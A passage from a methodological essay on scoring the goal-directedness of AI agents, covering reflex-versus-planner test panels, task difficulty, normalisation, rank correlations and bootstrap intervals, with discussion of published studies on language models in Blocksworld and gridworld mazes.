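Stopping the record when the agent first reaches the wall removes this distortion. A more general solution is to score every agent on the same states. The tester collects states from runs of several agents, places each agent in every state, and compares its next action with each model's prediction. Mini and colleagues similarly examine the agent at decision squares, where the two goals require different moves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 levels with the same walls and starting position, changing only the position of the cheese. This design shows where in the maze an agent stops pursuing the cheese, which an average over random levels would hide.

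Fixed states also have a drawback, because the agent would never reach some of them by itself, and training may not have taught it to act sensibly there. A low score on those states wouldn't show that the agent lacks a goal in the situations it does meet. The tester should therefore report separate scores for the agent's own runs and for the fixed states.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions may also distinguish true goals from spurious ones. A true goal would still predict the agent's behaviour when the environment changes, while a spurious goal would predict it only in familiar conditions. By this standard, "get the coin" is largely a spurious description of the CoinRun agents trained with the coin always in its usual place, even though their reward specified exactly that goal.

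## Separating the score from skill, task difficulty and amount of data

A more skilful agent, a harder task or a longer record can each raise a score, so a score can rank a panel of agents in the predicted order without measuring goal-directedness. To find out whether the score responds to goals, the tester has to hold skill, task difficulty and the amount of data fixed, or at least report them.

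### Pairs of agents with equal returns

Goal-directedness is different from skill, since a weak Go player may want to win just as much as a strong one. Testing planners with more and more noise can't separate the two, because the noise lowers both the score and the return, which is the total reward an agent collects in a run.

A better test compares an error-prone planner with a reflex agent that earns the same return. A corridor ends in a T-junction, and the target is on the right in 80 percent of runs. The reflex agent always turns right. The planner turns towards the target with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on. Both agents therefore reach the target 80 percent of the time. The table gives their savings in bits per decision when the goal-free model learns only how often the agent turns right.

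| Agent | Return | Goal model over chance | Goal-free model over chance | Goal model over goal-free model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy planner | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.10 | +0.18 |
| Reflex | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.00 | −0.72 |

The two agents tie when measured against chance. Known-reward MEG gives equal scores to the agents in every such pair, however complicated the board, because the only information it uses about an agent is its average reward. A score can separate the pair only if it uses a better goal-free model than chance or fits the reward. Alternatively, the tester can put the target on the left in half of the runs. The reflex's return then falls to 0.5 and its saving over chance falls to zero, while the planner's figures stay the same.

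On larger boards, the tester can run the reflex first and then adjust the planner's epsilon until their returns match. If the planner's random steps can include the best move, its return changes continuously from the optimum at an epsilon of 0 to chance at 1, so some epsilon will match any reflex that does better than chance. The panel should also include planners with systematic faults, such as a limited search depth.

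The T-junction is too simple to distinguish a planner from a reflex that steps towards a visible target, since both would make the same turn. Telling them apart requires boards with detours, where the best route first leads away from the target.

### Easy goals and hard goals

Even a perfect agent provides little evidence of a goal if random play would usually reach it too. For known-reward MEG, a simple case shows how little. Suppose the board has no random events, every run has the same start and the same number of moves, and the only reward is for reaching the goal. If the agent succeeds with probability p and random play with probability f, then

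saving per run = p × log2(p/f) + (1 − p) × log2((1 − p)/(1 − f))

A perfect agent saves log2(1/f) bits per run, where f is the fraction of runs in which random play reaches the goal. If f is one half, the agent saves 1 bit, even if the run contains hundreds of moves. On a task where random play succeeds in 1 percent of runs, an agent that succeeds in only 30 percent scores higher than that, at 1.12 bits per run.

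An agent can score higher than another because random play succeeds less often at its task. This is reasonable if the score measures evidence, since 30 successes in 100 runs are hard to explain by luck when random play would succeed only once. But it makes the scores misleading as a ranking of how strongly the agents pursue their goals. The same effect lowered the scores of optimal policies in CliffWorld when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region. The tester should therefore rank agents on the same boards with the same reward, and report how often random play succeeds.

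### Totals, averages and shares

The total saving is the right figure for deciding whether a particular record supports a goal, but a poor one for comparing agents with records of different lengths, because the maximum saving grows with the number of decisions.

The next table compares three hypothetical agents in a gridworld with four moves. It assumes that two moves tie for best at every step on the open board, and it leaves out the bits needed to state the goal and the error rate. The last column divides each agent's saving by what an exact planner would save on the same squares.

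| Agent | Decisions | Total (bits) | Per decision (bits) | Share of exact planner's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, open board | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Exact planner, maze | 20 | 40 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Planner with epsilon 0.5, maze | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 23% |

The noisy planner has the highest total score because its record is the longest. Dividing each total by the number of decisions moves the noisy planner to the bottom, but still ranks one perfect planner above another because their boards differ. It also hides the amount of evidence, since three decisions can give the same average as three thousand.

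Dividing the agent's saving by the exact planner's saving removes the effect of ties, but the resulting percentage doesn't show how easy the goal was. An agent that reaches a trivial goal perfectly gets 100 percent, and if almost every move is equally good, the tester divides one tiny number by another. Dividing by the theoretical maximum, which is 2 bits per decision here, avoids the tiny denominator but would give the perfect planner on the open board only 50 percent.

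The average saving per decision also depends on the length of the record if the score counts the bits needed to state the goal. For the mouse that goes the right way 80 percent of the time, the average is 0.01 bits after six decisions and 0.20 after twenty, though its behaviour hasn't changed. It seems best to report the total saving, the number of decisions and the saving as a share of the exact planner's, and to rank agents only on records of equal length.

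### Dividing by what the agent could have done

Instead of comparing an agent with a perfect planner, one can compare it with what its own abilities would allow. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They criticise earlier measures, including MEG, for ignoring differences in capability. Their score is a ratio of returns, not a code length:

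goal-directedness = (agent's return − random return) / (return with full use of its capabilities − random return)

All three returns are averages. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than random play. A score above 1 would mean the tester has misjudged the agent's capabilities.

The tests take place in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three, four or five blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A language model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. There are four main tasks:

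- In Information Gathering, the model measures the blocks and builds the highest tower it can from two of them.
- In Cognitive Effort, it knows the heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, but only has to state its answer.
- In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the towers. The environment replaces 20 percent of its actions with random ones, and adds a distracting Wikipedia excerpt to 20 percent of its status updates.
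- The Combined task adds the noisy measurements to Plan and Execute.

Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model could achieve by testing each ability separately. For Information Gathering, they measure the model's error when it estimates the height of one block. A simulation then takes the blocks from a real run, adds such errors to their heights, and picks the two that appear tallest. The true height of the resulting tower shows how well the model would do in the full task if it measured as carefully there as in the separate test.

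With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower 15 cm high on average and the best pair 17.5 cm. If two models both build towers of 16.5 cm, but one measures blocks well enough to reach 17.4 cm and the other only 16.5 cm, their scores are 1.5/2.4 = 0.63 and 1.5/1.5 = 1. The score distinguishes models with equal returns by how fully they use their skill. With three blocks, the gap between random and best shrinks from 2.5 cm to 1.25 cm, so the same error in measuring a model's return changes its score about twice as much.

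Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. They left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results on Information Gathering and the Combined task were consistent with full goal-directedness.

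The models often fell short because they measured too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when estimating the height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them.

The score also differed from task performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness scores on it because they built towers about as well as their separate tests predicted. The GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building in isolation but no better than the others in the full task, so they scored lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in Information Gathering, but they were still well below the level its abilities allowed.

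The length of the conversation might explain some of this, since language models often perform worse as their input gets longer. Everitt and colleagues checked by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks in turn in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so length was not the main cause.

The method depends on finding subtasks that need less motivation than the full task. If an agent is equally careless in both, the carelessness counts as a lack of ability and the agent scores 1. A planner with a fixed epsilon would therefore score 1, as long as the subtasks reveal its slips. The score also refers only to the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity.

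At the T-junction, the tester could measure the ability to turn towards a target by placing targets equally often on both sides. The clumsy planner succeeds 80 percent of the time, which predicts its return exactly, so its score is 1. The reflex succeeds half the time, which predicts a return no better than chance. Its actual return is higher, so the ratio is a positive number divided by zero, which is undefined. An agent whose return is higher than its measured abilities predict has probably benefited from the layout, and the tester should look for a reflex.

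### Wrong moves and wrong maps

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model saw a text map of the whole grid and chose one move at a time. The study used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with 10 grids for each combination and 10 runs on each grid.

Agreement with the A* planner fell from 97.3 percent of moves on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest. It was 100 percent on open grids and 66.6 percent in mazes without circular paths. These rates give a rough code length. If the wrong moves divide evenly among the other three directions, the model saves 0.55 of a possible 2 bits per decision in the mazes. On the open grids, where two moves usually tie for best, it saves about 1 bit. An agent that chose the best move 81 percent of the time in a maze would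 save as much per decision as a perfect agent on an open grid.

The researchers then changed the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. They found no statistically significant difference in success or accuracy across 300 pairs of grids, and concluded that task-relevant information drives the agent's behaviour.

That conclusion may be too strong. If the grid generator had no directional bias, even an agent that always went right would probably have passed, since reflecting the grids would help it about as often as hurt it. A test for reflexes should instead measure the absolute change in the result on each grid and compare it with the variation between repeated runs on the same grid.

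The agent's overall accuracy hid a bias towards keys. When a key was present but there was no door to unlock, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs. However, it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Under a goal model that lists only the target, these detours would look like random errors, so the tester should add "collect the key" to the candidate goals.

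The researchers also examined whether the agent's mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 percent of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers then calculated the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one.

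An agent that follows a good route on a bad map may be pursuing the goal with limited skill. Comparing its moves with the real grid alone can't show this. But some of the matches between its moves and the decoded map must be coincidences. A corridor has only two directions, so a decoded map that points the wrong way will often agree with a wrong move.

A compression score would also count the moves that the decoded map gets wrong. Across the five grid sizes, the agent's moves matched the best moves on the real grid about 87 percent of the time and the best moves on the decoded map 82.5 percent of the time. A goal model that used only the decoded map would therefore probably need more bits than one that used the real grid, even though the decoded map explains more than half of the agent's mistakes.

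Agreement rose above the figure for the real grid when the researchers allowed several candidate positions (up to ten) for the agent and the goal. But having more candidates makes it easier for any move to count as right. Specifying one of ten candidates at each step would take 3.3 bits, more than the 2 bits needed to specify the move itself.

The researchers also tried to change the agent's moves by replacing its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing the activity in one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts, but replacing it in all layers always did. The probe therefore shows that a layer contains information about the grid, but not that the agent's choice depends on that layer alone. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that accounts based on a system's internal mechanisms have demarcation problems of their own. Here, a tester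 must choose the layer, the probe and the number of candidate positions, and each choice can change how goal-directed the agent appears.

### Rank correlations and false attributions

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely a panel's observed order matches its predicted order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Agents that the tester expects to tie each get the average of the ranks they would occupy.

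A high correlation can hide the most important errors. This table uses invented numbers for a panel of eight planners with increasing noise, two reflex agents and two uniformly random agents. The score measures the saving over chance.

| Agent | Predicted rank | Score (bits per decision) | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five least noisy planners | 1 to 5 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 | 1 to 5 |
| Sixth planner | 6 | 0.45 | 7 |
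| Seventh planner | 7 | 0.30 | 9 |
| Eighth planner | 8 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Wall-turning reflex | 10.5 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Always-right reflex | 10.5 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Two random agents | 10.5 each | 0.01, 0.00 | 11 and 12 |

The rank correlation is 0.86, and the score correctly orders 55 of the 60 pairs of agents that the prediction puts in order. But if the tester had decided in advance to count any score above 0.1 bits as evidence of a goal, both reflexes would have passed. The false-attribution rate would then have been 50 percent among the four agents without goals and 100 percent among the reflexes.

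The correlation is high mainly because the score ranks the planners correctly among themselves and above the random agents. Sorting by return would do the same. Suppose a table of actions replaces chance as the goal-free model, and this pushes the reflex agents' scores below zero without changing the order of the other agents. The correlation rises only to 0.98, while the false-attribution rate falls from 50 percent to zero. The tester should therefore report false attributions separately for each kind of agent, and include the correlation between return and the predicted order for comparison.

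Two reflexes are too few to estimate an error rate. Even if the score had rejected both, the result would be compatible with a true false-attribution rate as high as 78 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 reflexes drawn at random from a population the tester has described, with no errors. The 2^−s bound gives a threshold for random agents but not for reflexes.

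A simpler test for equal-return pairs is to count how often the planner scores higher than its matched reflex. A score unrelated to goals would rank the planner higher in about half the pairs, and would do so in at least 15 of 20 independent pairs by luck in only about 2 percent of tests.

Correlations based on only a few models need similar caution. Everitt and colleagues report that their eight models kept roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a stable property. But with eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

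### Seeds, levels and repeated starts

A score also needs an interval that shows how much it might change with other training runs and levels. A bootstrap estimates this by repeatedly sampling the existing results with replacement and recalculating the score each time. Everitt and colleagues resample separately for three, four and five blocks because they chose the block counts themselves. They report the middle 95 percent of the recalculated scores.

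Their intervals may still be too narrow. As they describe the procedure, they resample the output of the 10,000 simulations that estimate what a model could achieve, but those simulations reuse errors from only about 30 test runs for each combination of subtask and number of blocks. Running more simulations doesn't add information about the model's abilities, so the bootstrap should resample the subtask runs first and then repeat the simulation.

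Runs on the same level are not independent. In the grid study, each combination of size and density had 100 runs on only 10 grids. If half of the variation in accuracy came from differences between grids, those 100 runs would give only about as much information as 18 runs on separate grids. For trained agents, the tester should resample whole training seeds and whole levels, because treating every decision as a separate observation would make the confidence intervals far too narrow.

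Excluding runs can also distort a comparison. Everitt and colleagues dropped runs that a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, and this happened more often with smaller models. If those runs would have earned little, leaving them out raises the smaller models' scores. The tester can report the score with and without them.

Fitting the reward adds another source of error. The program may not find the best reward, so the fitted score is only a lower bound. If some agents are harder to fit than others, this error can change their ranking. For example, a planner might score below a reflex agent only because the program found the best reward for the reflex agent but not for the planner.

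A fit started from one random network can miss the best reward, so the remedy is to start it from many. When the tester knows the agent's whole policy, each result is a valid lower bound on the score, so the highest is the best estimate and the average is too low. If a single start has a 20 percent chance of finding the best reward, the chance that every start misses it is about 11 percent with ten starts and 1 percent with twenty.

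When the tester has only a sample of recorded moves, the highest result may also reflect overfitting. The tester should then choose the reward using one set of runs and score it on another, with the same number of starts for every agent, including the random ones.
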